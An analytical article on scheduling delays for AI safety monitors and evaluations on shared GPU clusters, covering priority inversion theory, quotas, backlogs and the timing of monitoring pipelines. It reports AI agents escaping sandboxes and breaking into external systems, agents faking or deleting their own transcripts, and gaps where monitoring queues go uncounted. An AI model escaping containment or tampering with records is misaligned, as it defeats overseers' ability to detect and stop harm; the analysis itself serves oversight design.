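# Priority inversion on shared AI accelerators: can priority inheritance or priority ceilings protect safety monitoring and evaluation?

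## Shared accelerators, schedulers and the meaning of priority inversion

Priority inversion is a scheduling fault in which a high-priority job has to wait for a lower-priority one. Engineers of real-time systems, such as those that control aircraft and car brakes, have known of it since at least 1980 and have two standard remedies. Under priority inheritance, a job that holds a shared resource temporarily takes the priority of the most urgent job waiting for it. Under a priority ceiling, each resource has a level fixed in advance, equal to the priority of the most urgent job that may use it. Engineers developed both remedies for single processors, where a job typically holds a resource for a small fraction of a second.

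AI laboratories train and run models on large pools of accelerators, the chips (GPUs, or Google's TPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. The same pools often also run oversight jobs, meaning safety evaluations and safety monitors (classifiers or models that review another model's activity). These jobs compete for chips with capability workloads, which are training, reinforcement learning, data generation and other work that makes or serves stronger models. When an oversight job waits, a model may train further, or go into use, before anyone has checked it.

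Whether priority inheritance or priority ceilings would help a delayed oversight job depends on why the job is waiting. The term "priority inversion" is easily applied to several kinds of delay that need different remedies. No published study seems to have tested either method on oversight jobs, so this analysis relies heavily on definitions.

### What runs on an accelerator cluster

A cluster is a set of servers, or nodes, connected by a fast network, and each server commonly has eight accelerators. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters that Meta runs for research, one with about 16,000 GPUs and one with about 8,000. Users submit some 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster, and both clusters stay more than 80% busy. Over 90% of the jobs use less than one server, but together they use less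 than 10% of the GPU time. On the larger cluster, jobs of 256 GPUs or more use over 66% of the GPU time.

The mix is even more lopsided on clusters dedicated to building language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of work in 2023 on two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a total of 4,704 GPUs. The clusters handled data preparation, pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), alignment to what users want, and evaluation. Finished models ran elsewhere. On one cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs and 94.0% of the GPU time, while evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs and 0.8% of the GPU time. Those evaluations mainly gave developers feedback on model quality, so they are only a loose proxy for safety evaluations.

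A single scheduler may have to place jobs of very different sizes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, reports that pretraining the larger model used 6,144 GPUs. The same scheduler also has to place debugging runs that need one server.

### How a scheduler shares out the chips

The scheduler is the software that decides which job gets which accelerators, and when. Many clusters use Slurm, which comes from supercomputing. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads on Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2025) calls it the de facto foundation of modern GPU clusters. Others use Kubernetes, a general system for running software across many machines, sometimes with an add-on such as Kueue to manage job queues.

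Jobs that cannot start at once wait in a queue, where the scheduler ranks them by priority. In Kubernetes, priority is a whole number set by the job's named class. A job without a class gets zero unless an administrator has set another default. Slurm instead calculates each job's priority, and its *Multifactor Priority Plugin* lists nine factors, including how long the job has waited, how big it is, and whether its owners have used more or less than their promised share of the machine.

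The priority number therefore reflects fairness and housekeeping as well as importance. Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* describes priority as the importance of one piece of work relative to others, but the software uses only the number someone entered. A laboratory could believe that safety evaluations matter most and still run them at priority zero because nobody set a priority.

The order in which jobs start depends on what the scheduler does when a job does not fit, as well as on priority. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* describes a strict setting in which an older job that does not fit holds up newer jobs that would. This can leave chips idle. When the top job does not fit, plain Kubernetes tries lower-priority jobs instead, so small jobs can repeatedly start before a large one.

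Quotas also mean that a job can have a very high priority and still have no claim on most of the cluster. Meta caps the number of GPUs each group of users can have, based on its project's allocation. Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* explains how queues can borrow one another's unused quota, but Kueue limits when a job may evict work from another queue. A job may do so, for example, if its own queue would still be within its quota afterwards.

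The parts of a large training job exchange results constantly, so some of them can't do useful work without the rest. Gang scheduling therefore starts all the parts together or not at all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 GPUs, describes how, without gang scheduling, a 60-node job that gets only some of its nodes deadlocks while setting up communication, and the GPUs it holds sit idle until the rest arrive. Kubernetes (2026) moved its built-in gang scheduling to beta only in September of that year, together with an option to evict a group only as a whole.

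Preemption means taking accelerators away from a running job so that another can use them. Kubernetes gives the evicted job a grace period, 30 seconds by default, before killing it. The choice of which jobs to evict matters a great deal. Poolside at first used a scheduler that emptied entire servers, evicting unrelated jobs in the process. The replacement scheduler chooses the evictions that displace the least work.

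Checkpoints make preemption practical by limiting how much work a job loses. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model and its training state, from which a run can resume or an evaluation can start. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs typically save one every hour, so a job preempted without warning loses half an hour of work on average, or 512 GPU-hours if it runs on 1,024 GPUs.

### The three-job example

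*Experience with Processes and Monitors in Mesa* (Lampson and Redell, 1980) contains what became the classic example of priority inversion. The "monitors" in the title are locks in a programming language, not safety monitors. A lock lets only one job at a time access shared data, and the work a job does while holding the lock is a critical section.

Three jobs, of low, middle and high priority, share one processor. The low- and high-priority jobs also share data protected by a lock, and the middle-priority job never uses that data.

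1. The low-priority job takes the lock.
2. The middle-priority job arrives and takes the processor. The low-priority job still has the lock.
3. The high-priority job arrives and takes the processor in turn.
4. The high-priority job tries to take the lock, cannot, and has to wait.
5. The middle-priority job runs again, because it now has the highest priority of any job able to run.

The high-priority job is waiting for the low-priority job to release the lock, but the low-priority job cannot run because the medium-priority job has the processor. Suppose the low-priority job needs two more milliseconds with the data and the medium-priority job runs for ten seconds. The high-priority job then waits ten seconds for two milliseconds of work, and longer if more medium-priority jobs arrive.

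Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990) built the theory in *Priority Inheritance Protocols* on this example. They define priority inversion as lower-priority jobs blocking a higher-priority one. By that definition, even the two-millisecond delay is an inversion, but it is harmless and necessary because two jobs must not change the same data at once. It can last only as long as the low-priority job needs to finish its critical section. The ten-second delay has no such limit because it depends on jobs that have nothing to do with the lock. Sha and colleagues call this "uncontrolled" priority inversion, also known as unbounded inversion. Inheritance and ceilings are meant to remove the unbounded part, and the 1990 paper proves limits on what remains.

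A simple way to limit priority inversion is to forbid preemption while a job holds a lock. Sha and colleagues accept this only for very short critical sections, because once a low-priority job enters a long one, even urgent jobs that never touch the shared data have to wait. This problem is serious on accelerator clusters, where a job may hold its chips for days (Meta's limit is seven).

Lampson and Redell also pointed out that this kind of priority inversion requires a third job with a priority between those of the two jobs sharing a lock. It cannot occur if only jobs of adjacent priorities share locks.

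### When the waiting job has the lower priority

Under a rule in the 1990 paper, a job does not count as blocked while it waits for higher-priority work or for equal-priority work that arrived earlier. In both cases the priority order is working as intended.

This rule excludes what may well be the most common delay to evaluations. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, the scheduler reserved most of the accelerators for pretraining, so only pretraining could claim them on demand. Evaluations ran at lower priority on the rest and had the longest queueing delays of any kind of job. This is not priority inversion in the strict sense, because the evaluations were waiting for jobs that outranked them. Priority inheritance would therefore not help, since it only raises the priority of a job that is holding up a more urgent one. Meta's clusters are similar in that large jobs tend to have high priority and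 small ones the lowest.

Two other terms, starvation and missed deadlines, fit these cases better. A job starves when it waits indefinitely because others always go first. The textbook cure is ageing, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits, and Slurm's waiting-time factor can do this. A job that waits three days and then runs has not starved, but if its result was due on the second day, it has missed its deadline and the result comes too late to be useful.

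A criticality inversion occurs when a more important job waits because a less important one has the higher assigned priority. The term comes from de Niz, Lakshmanan and Rajkumar's *On the Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Task Sets* (2009). They had in mind cars in which the anti-lock brakes share a processor with the navigation system. Engineers of such systems normally assign priorities so that as much work as possible meets its deadlines, for instance by favouring tasks that recur often, and not according to importance.

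De Niz and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. The less important task has the higher priority and needs 2 units of time in every 4. The more important task usually needs 2.5 units but occasionally needs 5, and its deadline is at time 8. The less important task takes 4 of the first 8 units, which leaves 4 for the more important task. When that task needs 5, it misses its deadline even though the scheduler followed the priorities exactly.

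Ranking tasks by importance removes the problem but can make less important tasks miss their deadlines. In the same example, the important task would run first, normally for 2.5 units. The other task, which needs 2 units by time 4, would then finish at 4.5, so it would be late whenever the two start together, even without an overload. De Niz and colleagues warn that this ranking can waste much of the processor. As a compromise, they propose keeping the ordinary priorities until the last moment at which the important task can still finish on time, then suspending everything less important. In their example, that moment is time 5.

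At an AI laboratory, an evaluation stuck behind training is a criticality inversion only if the laboratory ranks the evaluation as more important. If the laboratory ranks training first in both its policy and its scheduler, there is no inversion, and anyone who thinks the evaluation should run first disagrees with the policy.

### Telling the cases apart

Whether a delay is a priority inversion depends on which job has the higher assigned priority in the scheduler's records, which may differ from the ranking in a policy document. If the running job has the higher priority, the delay is ordinary queueing, starvation or criticality inversion, and any remedy lies in changing the ranking or the division of the chips. Under ageing, a job's priority rises as it waits, so an evaluation may start below a training job and climb above it. From then on, the wait is a priority inversion.

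One test for priority inversion is whether the other job holds something that the waiting job needs. In the three-job example, the low-priority job keeps the lock but loses the processor. On a cluster, the job usually holds the accelerators themselves and is normally running on them, so no medium-priority job is keeping it from finishing. The full three-job pattern needs a second resource. Suppose an evaluation needs a checkpoint that a low-priority job is converting to another format, and a medium-priority training job has evicted the conversion. That would repeat Lampson and Redell's example, with a delay of hours instead of milliseconds. If the other job holds nothing that the waiting job needs, the cause may be a quota or a gang that does not fit.

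Taking a lock away in the middle of a critical section risks leaving the data half-changed. Accelerators are easier to reclaim, but how easy depends on the job. *ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for sharing GPUs between models, notes that training jobs can be interrupted for minutes, whereas a model that answers live requests must be back within seconds and may hold requests that cannot be rerun.

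Scheduling rules can also prevent accelerators from being reclaimed even when the hardware would allow it. *DeepShare* (2026), a scheduler for clusters with many tenants, never evicts jobs in its "guaranteed" class. Meta's scheduler cannot preempt a job in its first two hours, so a high-priority evaluation that arrives just after a batch of low-priority jobs has started could suffer a true priority inversion. The inversion would last about two hours at most, provided that freed GPUs do not keep going to new small jobs. Kubernetes offers a class of jobs that go to the front of the queue but never evict anything. An evaluation in that class waits, with no set limit, until enough accelerators come free. If it repeatedly fails to fit, the scheduler tries it less often, and lower-priority jobs can start in the meantime.

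Hardware limits within a single chip can cause priority inversion. *MESC* (Guan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports both priority inversion and criticality inversion on an accelerator design for embedded systems, because the chip could not switch tasks partway through a computation. An urgent task had to wait for the current one to end, which took from tens of thousands to several hundred million clock cycles.

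## What monitoring and safety evaluations need from a cluster: compute and deadlines

Oversight jobs have very different deadlines, so a delay matters more for some than for others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides methods by what each can reveal, into fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, which stress-test a model. For scheduling, sorting jobs by what happens when they run late is more useful, and it gives three kinds: checks inside the monitored model's own computation, reviews shortly after an action, and batches of evaluations on checkpoints.

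### Checks inside the model's own computation

The fastest checks examine a model's activations while it is producing text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). A small classifier can learn which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany, for example, an attempted break-in.

Such a classifier can need very little compute. For example, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token. A classifier that multiplies 10,000 activations by 10,000 learned weights and adds up the results needs about 20,000, one ten-millionth as many.

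A check like this normally runs on the same accelerators as the model, so it has no queue of its own. If the job loses its accelerators, both stop, and a delay slows both, so the model can't get ahead of the check. But a small classifier can do little more than flag something as suspicious. A larger system then has to investigate, and it needs its own accelerators.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a check that also needs little compute but runs after each response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Claude replies with a brief verdict that includes the type of harm and a priority for human review. The conversation is still in the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the model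 only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The self-assessment probably takes little compute only if it runs promptly. Cache memory is scarce, and once a server has cleared a conversation to make room for others, the model has to process the whole text again. Anthropic uses the method to catch people misusing Claude. It would be a weaker safeguard against a model that misbehaves of its own accord, because that model might also misreport what it did.

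### Reviews shortly after an action

In a review, a separate model reads the record of what an agent has done. The agent can keep working while its record waits to be read, so the review can fall behind.

In March 2026, OpenAI described one such monitor, which covered the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can reach some internal systems and in some cases try to alter safeguards. IT Brief UK reported that the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each agent's actions and reasoning after the session ended. It gave each session a category and a severity level, and passed suspicious cases to people.

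OpenAI said that this monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of completion. That is prompt for a short session, but if an agent does something harmful one hour into a six-hour session, the review could come five and a half hours later and still fall within 30 minutes of the session's end.

OpenAI introduced a broader system in August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes that level as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems without help.

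The main account of the new system is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers run at every token that the model produces.
2. When a classifier raises a concern, the system escalates it to automated investigators, which become more sophisticated and use more compute at each step. They look at the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events. They are searching for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
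3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system has "surfaced" concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, they require it whenever the model uses tools.

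OpenAI's promised follow-up, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), divides the automated part of detection into activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by human responders. A case could wait for accelerators at each automated layer after the probes.

The last step, stopping the model, is now fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop, and the software that runs the model rejects that job's next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions. In sufficiently risky cases, the monitor can pause a job without waiting for staff.

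### When the clock starts

If staff have to decide, the published limits add up to about an hour: 30 minutes for the alert, 30 for the decision and 35 seconds for the stop. OpenAI's own wording gives two 30-minute windows, and so does *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), which drew on a company briefing. The Next Web's summary could be read as giving a single 30-minute window for everything.

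The hour starts when the system has "surfaced" the activity, which could mean either of two things. It could mean when a classifier first flags something, so any time the flag then waits for an investigator counts towards the 30 minutes. It could also mean when an investigator confirms that the activity is concerning, so the earlier wait doesn't count. A flag could then sit in a queue for three hours and OpenAI would still meet its target.

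The uncounted period matters for priority inversion because competition for accelerators would show up there. Paging someone takes almost no compute, but running a large model over a long record takes a lot. A target measured from the agent's action to the alert would cover both steps. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published a comparable target for internal monitoring.

### How many accelerators monitoring needs

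OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than updating its weights. At that rate, monitoring agents that run on 1,000 GPUs would take about 200 more.

The overhead on a whole reinforcement learning run is smaller, because the run includes updating the weights as well as inference, in which the model attempts tasks. If the attempts took 70% of a run's GPU time (an invented figure), monitoring would add 14% to the run. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how many accelerators the system needs.

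Safety evaluations add to this demand because the August rules cover evaluations in which a model uses tools. At the average rate, an evaluation on 100 GPUs would need about 20 more for the monitoring. A laboratory that reserves accelerators for its evaluations but not for the monitors could be unable to run those evaluations under its own rules.

The 20% is also an average. The classifiers run all the time, but the compute-heavy investigators run only when there is something to investigate, so demand can jump when many agents misbehave at once. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI models to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for a higher limit on its use of those models. The limit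 rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million, and the analysis used roughly $400,000 of credits.

If the transcripts averaged two million tokens (an illustrative guess), reading them all once would take 65 minutes at the first limit and 6.5 minutes at the last. METR was constrained by a quota, so neither a higher place in a queue nor priority inheritance would have helped.

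### How a backlog builds

A shortage of accelerators affects reviews differently from most other jobs because new work keeps arriving. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for OpenAI's 20%.

Agents run on 1,000 GPUs and generate 200 GPU-hours of monitoring work every hour. Monitoring should have 200 GPUs, but a capability workload is holding 50 of them. The remaining 150 do 150 GPU-hours of work an hour, so the backlog grows by 50 GPU-hours an hour.

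If monitoring handles the oldest records first, each new record waits for the whole backlog ahead of it. The wait is the backlog in GPU-hours divided by the number of GPUs working on it. After an hour and a half the backlog is 75 GPU-hours, which 150 GPUs take half an hour to clear. From then on, new records wait more than 30 minutes.

Giving back the 50 GPUs stops the backlog from growing but never clears it, because 200 GPUs can only keep up with new work. The wait shortens a little, since more GPUs share the same backlog, and then stays constant.

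| Length of the shortage | Backlog | Wait with 150 GPUs | Wait after returning to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 75 GPU-hours | 30 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 8 hours | 400 GPU-hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| 24 hours | 1,200 GPU-hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |

To catch up, monitoring needs more than 200 GPUs for a while. With 250, it would clear the eight-hour backlog in another eight hours. The laboratory could instead slow the agents down. If it cut them to 500 GPUs, they would generate only 100 GPU-hours of monitoring work an hour, and even 150 monitoring GPUs would reduce the backlog. It could also skip some reviews or review the most suspicious records first. Urgent cases would then get prompt attention, but the least suspicious records might wait indefinitely.

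The shortage is worse if the 50 GPUs are used to run more agents. Agents then run on 1,050 GPUs and need another 210 for monitoring, so the backlog grows by 60 GPU-hours an hour instead of 50. The wait reaches 30 minutes after 75 minutes.

This persistence limits how well the classic theory of priority inversion applies, because the theory deals mainly with blocking time, the longest that a job can wait for lower-priority work. Suppose monitoring has the higher priority but the scheduler, like Meta's, can't preempt a job in its first two hours. The inversion ends after two hours at most. By then the backlog is 100 GPU-hours, and from then on, even with all 200 GPUs back at work, every new record waits half an hour. For a continuous stream of reviews, a limit on blocking is useful only if the cluster also has spare capacity to catch up afterwards.

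Real monitoring would need some spare capacity even without an inversion, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average job length, where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. The average wait is therefore 4 job-lengths at 80% and 19 at 95%. Waits are much shorter in a large pool of GPUs at the same load, but in both cases they grow without limit at 100%. However, the spare monitoring GPUs look like waste to anyone trying to keep a cluster busy.

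### What a late review costs

A review can't undo an action, so its value depends on how much harm can still be prevented when it arrives. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems," but it wasn't running at the time.

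A day's warning leaves enough time to spend an hour on alerts and decisions. Even in the backlog example, the shortage would have to last three days before new records waited a full day. Missing coverage did more damage in that incident than slow coverage would have. But this is OpenAI's judgement of its own system, made in hindsight, and the break-in took agents a long time to prepare. An agent that deletes a database or sends out stolen data may need only minutes.

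Delay can also make the evidence less reliable, because agents that can reach their own records have more time to change them while a monitoring job waits in the queue. Henry notes METR's finding that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it on a small scale.

Late review causes another problem in reinforcement learning, because the training software typically updates the model soon after scoring a batch of attempts. If an attempt earned a high score by breaking a rule and the review comes eight hours later, the model may already have learned from it. Pausing the run then prevents further harm, but removing what the model learned might mean going back to an earlier checkpoint.

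### Evaluations of checkpoints

Evaluations of a saved checkpoint can wait longer, because the checkpoint doesn't change in the meantime. Their deadline is the next decision that depends on the result, such as whether to continue training, give the model to staff or release it.

Suppose a set of tests needs 600 GPU-hours and the decision is 24 hours away. The tests take six hours on 100 GPUs, so they can wait 18 hours and still finish in time. They could take one hour on 600 GPUs if the work divides evenly, but if it includes a single agent task that takes four hours, the tests would take at least that long however many GPUs the laboratory added. Evaluations need a burst of accelerators by a certain time, whereas reviews need a steady supply.

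If the decision doesn't wait for the result, training continues from a checkpoint that nobody has evaluated. Say a run uses 1,000 GPUs, and its evaluation waits three days in the queue and then takes six hours. By the time the result arrives, the run has used another 78,000 GPU-hours. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, as large jobs at Meta typically do, the tested one is 78 checkpoints behind the latest.

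If the result is bad, the laboratory can return to the old checkpoint and lose three days of training, or keep the newer model and try to repair it. The longer the evaluation was delayed, the more training a return would discard, and the more tempting it is to keep going. Under gating, a rule that training may not proceed until the evaluation has finished, the same delay would instead leave GPUs idle or reassigned to other jobs.

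When OpenAI could not rule out from preliminary evaluations that its model Astra had Critical cyber capability, it began to set up isolated testing environments, tighten limits on network and tool access, and strengthen protection for the model's weights. It also extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. If those evaluations had waited a week in a queue, Astra could have run for that week under the looser rules.

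## How evaluation jobs come to wait in the cluster queue

A checkpoint evaluation has a deadline, but the scheduler normally has no record of it. The scheduler chooses which jobs to start based on the number of GPUs requested, the job's priority and the team's quota, and any of these can keep an evaluation from starting.

### From submission to start

The details vary between schedulers, but the path a job takes is broadly similar. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Kant*, describe a Kubernetes-based scheduler that the Chinese equipment maker ZTE has installed in several AI data centres. An evaluation would go through it as follows:

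1. The job enters a queue that belongs to its own team.
2. Kant checks whether the team has enough unused quota for the type of GPU requested. If it doesn't, the job waits.
3. Kant ranks the jobs that pass this check, using priority, submission time and size.
4. Kant checks whether enough GPUs are free. A distributed job passes only if all the GPUs it needs are free at once.
5. Kant picks specific GPUs. If this fails, it removes any parts of the job it has already placed and returns the job to the queue.

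How long jobs wait depends heavily on what the scheduler does when the job at the front of the queue doesn't fit. Kant offers a strict rule, which makes every job behind it wait, a looser rule, which lets smaller jobs overtake, and a compromise called backfill. Under backfill, smaller jobs may overtake until the front job has waited for a set time, and Kant then evicts them to make room.

A one-GPU evaluation queued behind a 1,000-GPU training run could wait for days under the strict rule. Under backfill, it could start at once but might not finish. Suppose the evaluation needs six hours, saves no partial results and starts four hours before the training run reaches its limit. Kant would evict it after four hours, and it would have to start again.

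Many schedulers use a more restricted form of backfill, in which a small job may go first only if it should finish before the large one can start. This depends on the run time the user declares. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, examined 7,399 jobs on a Princeton University cluster with 319 GPUs and found that only about 20% of the declared times were within a factor of two of the actual ones. If a user requests 24 hours for a one-hour evaluation, to be safe, the evaluation can't run in any gap shorter than 24 hours. Asking for too little is also risky, because the scheduler stops a job that reaches its limit. About a third of the Princeton jobs ended that way, though some users had planned for it.

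### Quotas and capacity held for training

A quota can block an evaluation even when GPUs are idle. In one of Kant's two modes, a team can never exceed its quota. In the other, it can borrow GPUs that other teams aren't using, but those teams can take them back by evicting the borrower's jobs. A safety team with a small quota would either wait or run on GPUs it could lose at any time.

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs that ran on Microsoft's Philly cluster over 75 days in late 2017. Among jobs that used two to four GPUs, 40.6% of delays occurred because the team had used up its quota, compared with 2.1% among jobs that used more than eight. The jobs trained image and speech models, among others, so the figures are better for illustrating how quotas delay jobs than for predicting today's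 rates.

A scheduler can also hold GPUs for a training run that hasn't started. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Arnold, a scheduler at ByteDance. Once staff have planned a pretraining run, Arnold reserves servers for it and tries to place other jobs elsewhere. A job may use the reserved servers only if Arnold predicts that it will finish before the run begins; otherwise it waits. One run that Arnold placed used more than 9,600 GPUs, over half the cluster, for more than a month.

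Suppose such a run is due to start in five hours, the rest of the cluster is full, and an evaluation needs six hours. The evaluation has to wait even though more than half the cluster is idle. Priority inheritance would raise the training run's priority, but that couldn't shorten the wait, because the run hasn't started and has no work in progress to finish sooner.

### Long runs and scattered GPUs

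An evaluation without reserved GPUs often has to wait for a running job to end, which can take a long time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan that one language-model project had to itself. Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of the GPU time. Of the jobs on 17 to 32 servers, 13.6% ran for more than a week.

The end of a training run is also hard to predict. Users on this cluster commonly set a generous number of training steps, watched the results and stopped the run once it was no longer useful. Jobs that were eventually cancelled used 73.5% of the GPU time. A scheduler that relied on declared end times would often predict that GPUs would come free much later than they did. It might then overestimate an evaluation team's wait, or start a long job on idle GPUs that would soon have been useful for something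 else.

Even when enough GPUs are free, they may be spread across too many servers for an evaluation to use. If ten servers each have one free GPU, an evaluation that needs eight GPUs in a single server can't start. This problem, called fragmentation, was common on Philly. When two thirds of the GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty.

Philly's scheduler spent two to three minutes trying to gather GPUs for a distributed job. If it couldn't get enough of them close together, it released those it had and tried again two minutes later. After a fixed number of failures, it accepted GPUs that were further apart, which let the job start but made it run less efficiently. Fragmentation, where the free GPUs are too scattered, still caused about 80% of all waiting time among jobs with two or more GPUs. Jeon and colleagues explain that preemption dealt easily with delays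 caused by quotas, but not with those caused by fragmentation.

Letting small jobs overtake larger ones can break up the free space further. But on Philly, in 85% of the cases where a job that needed five or more GPUs was overtaken, it waited no longer than it otherwise would have. This suggests that small evaluations could often go ahead of a training run that is waiting for enough free GPUs, without delaying it.

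Small jobs also waited less at Princeton. In data from autumn 2024, the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs using one GPU and two days for jobs using several. Small evaluations should therefore have relatively short waits on an ordinary shared cluster. Evaluations of the largest models are likely to wait as long as other large jobs, because the model alone may fill one or more servers.

### Why the smallest jobs waited longest in Shanghai

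*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports the reverse pattern at Shanghai AI Laboratory between March and August 2023. Evaluations waited longest, even though they were the shortest jobs and typically needed fewer than four GPUs. Pretraining jobs often needed more than 100.

The paper plots the waits as curves, one for each type of job. Exact figures would have to be calculated from the laboratory's public job logs, *AcmeTrace*, and might not match the curves exactly because the logs list about 470,000 GPU jobs, compared with roughly 684,000 in the paper.

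The long waits came from the laboratory's own rules, which reserved most GPUs for pretraining and gave evaluations low priority on the rest. The laboratory had a reason not to rely on preemption instead, because large training runs take a long time to recover from an interruption. According to the paper, this makes schedulers built around preemption a poor fit for this kind of work.

On Kalos, the larger of the two clusters, evaluations were 92.9% of the jobs but used only 0.8% of the GPU time. Kalos had 2,416 GPUs, so even if all of them had been busy for the full six months, about 19 GPUs running constantly could have done all the evaluation work. The total amount of evaluation is therefore too small to explain the waits, but the limited spare capacity and the way the evaluations arrived can explain them.

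The laboratory tested every checkpoint on around 60 datasets and typically submitted all the evaluation jobs at once. Suppose 63 one-GPU jobs take four minutes each and eight GPUs are free (the four minutes and the eight GPUs are invented). Eight jobs start immediately, and the last ones start after 28 minutes. The average wait is almost 14 minutes, although no training job delays them. With 32 free GPUs, it would be about two minutes.

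Part of the delay therefore came from evaluations waiting for one another. The jobs in a batch have equal priority, so this isn't priority inversion. A limit on each team's share can make the batch take even longer. By default, *DeepShare* lets each team bring forward low-priority work worth at most twice its quota, and the rest stays in the team's own queue.

The waits in Shanghai could be called a mild form of starvation by policy. The scheduler was working as intended, but the rules kept the evaluations short of GPUs, although they did eventually run. Ageing, the usual cure for starvation, would have done little. It could have moved an old evaluation ahead of newer jobs in the queue for spare GPUs, but it wouldn't have made more GPUs available.

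How far this applies to safety evaluations is uncertain, because the laboratory was mainly measuring general model quality. The paper mentions toxicity and fairness as things worth testing but doesn't single out any safety evaluations. A laboratory might give a test for dangerous capabilities a much higher priority than a routine benchmark, but both would wait if it submitted both as "evaluation" jobs through the same queue.

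### Making evaluations faster without moving them up

The laboratory's remedy was to waste less of the GPU time that evaluations got. When it tested a 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the job held its GPU for about 3 minutes 40 seconds. The job spent the first 65 seconds loading the model and preparing the data, and the last 42 seconds running the programs the model had written, while the GPU sat idle. Only about half of the total time was spent getting answers from the model.

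The laboratory built a "trial coordinator" that changed three things:

- **Loading.** When several evaluations started on the same server, each fetched its own copy of the model over a shared link of 25 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, a single copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes at least 4.5 seconds, and eight copies at least 36. The coordinator instead loads the model into the server's main memory once, and every evaluation there reads it from that copy.
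- **Scoring.** The evaluation saves the model's answers to a file and gives up the GPU. A separate job then scores them on ordinary processors. This matters most for slow scoring, which could take up to 30 minutes.
- **Dividing the work.** Staff know roughly how long each dataset takes, so the coordinator can combine short ones, split long ones and spread them evenly over the GPUs. It starts those with slow scoring first, so that the scoring overlaps with other evaluations.

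In a test with 63 datasets, the coordinator finished the batch 1.3 times as fast on one server and 1.8 times as fast on four. It shortens the time evaluations spend waiting for one another, but it doesn't give the batch a higher priority or access to reserved GPUs. If a hypothetical batch waits 10 hours for its first GPU and then runs for 90 minutes, a 1.8-fold speed-up saves 40 minutes out of 11.5 hours.

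Moving the scoring to the end would probably help less with evaluations of agents. An agent alternates between generating text and using tools, so its GPU may still be idle many times during a task.

### Practice since 2023

The Shanghai trace is more than three years old, and models and clusters have changed a great deal since. Researchers still use it to test schedulers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it alongside the Philly trace in *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models*. No newer trace seems to include how long evaluations wait, so it isn't clear whether they still wait longer than other jobs.

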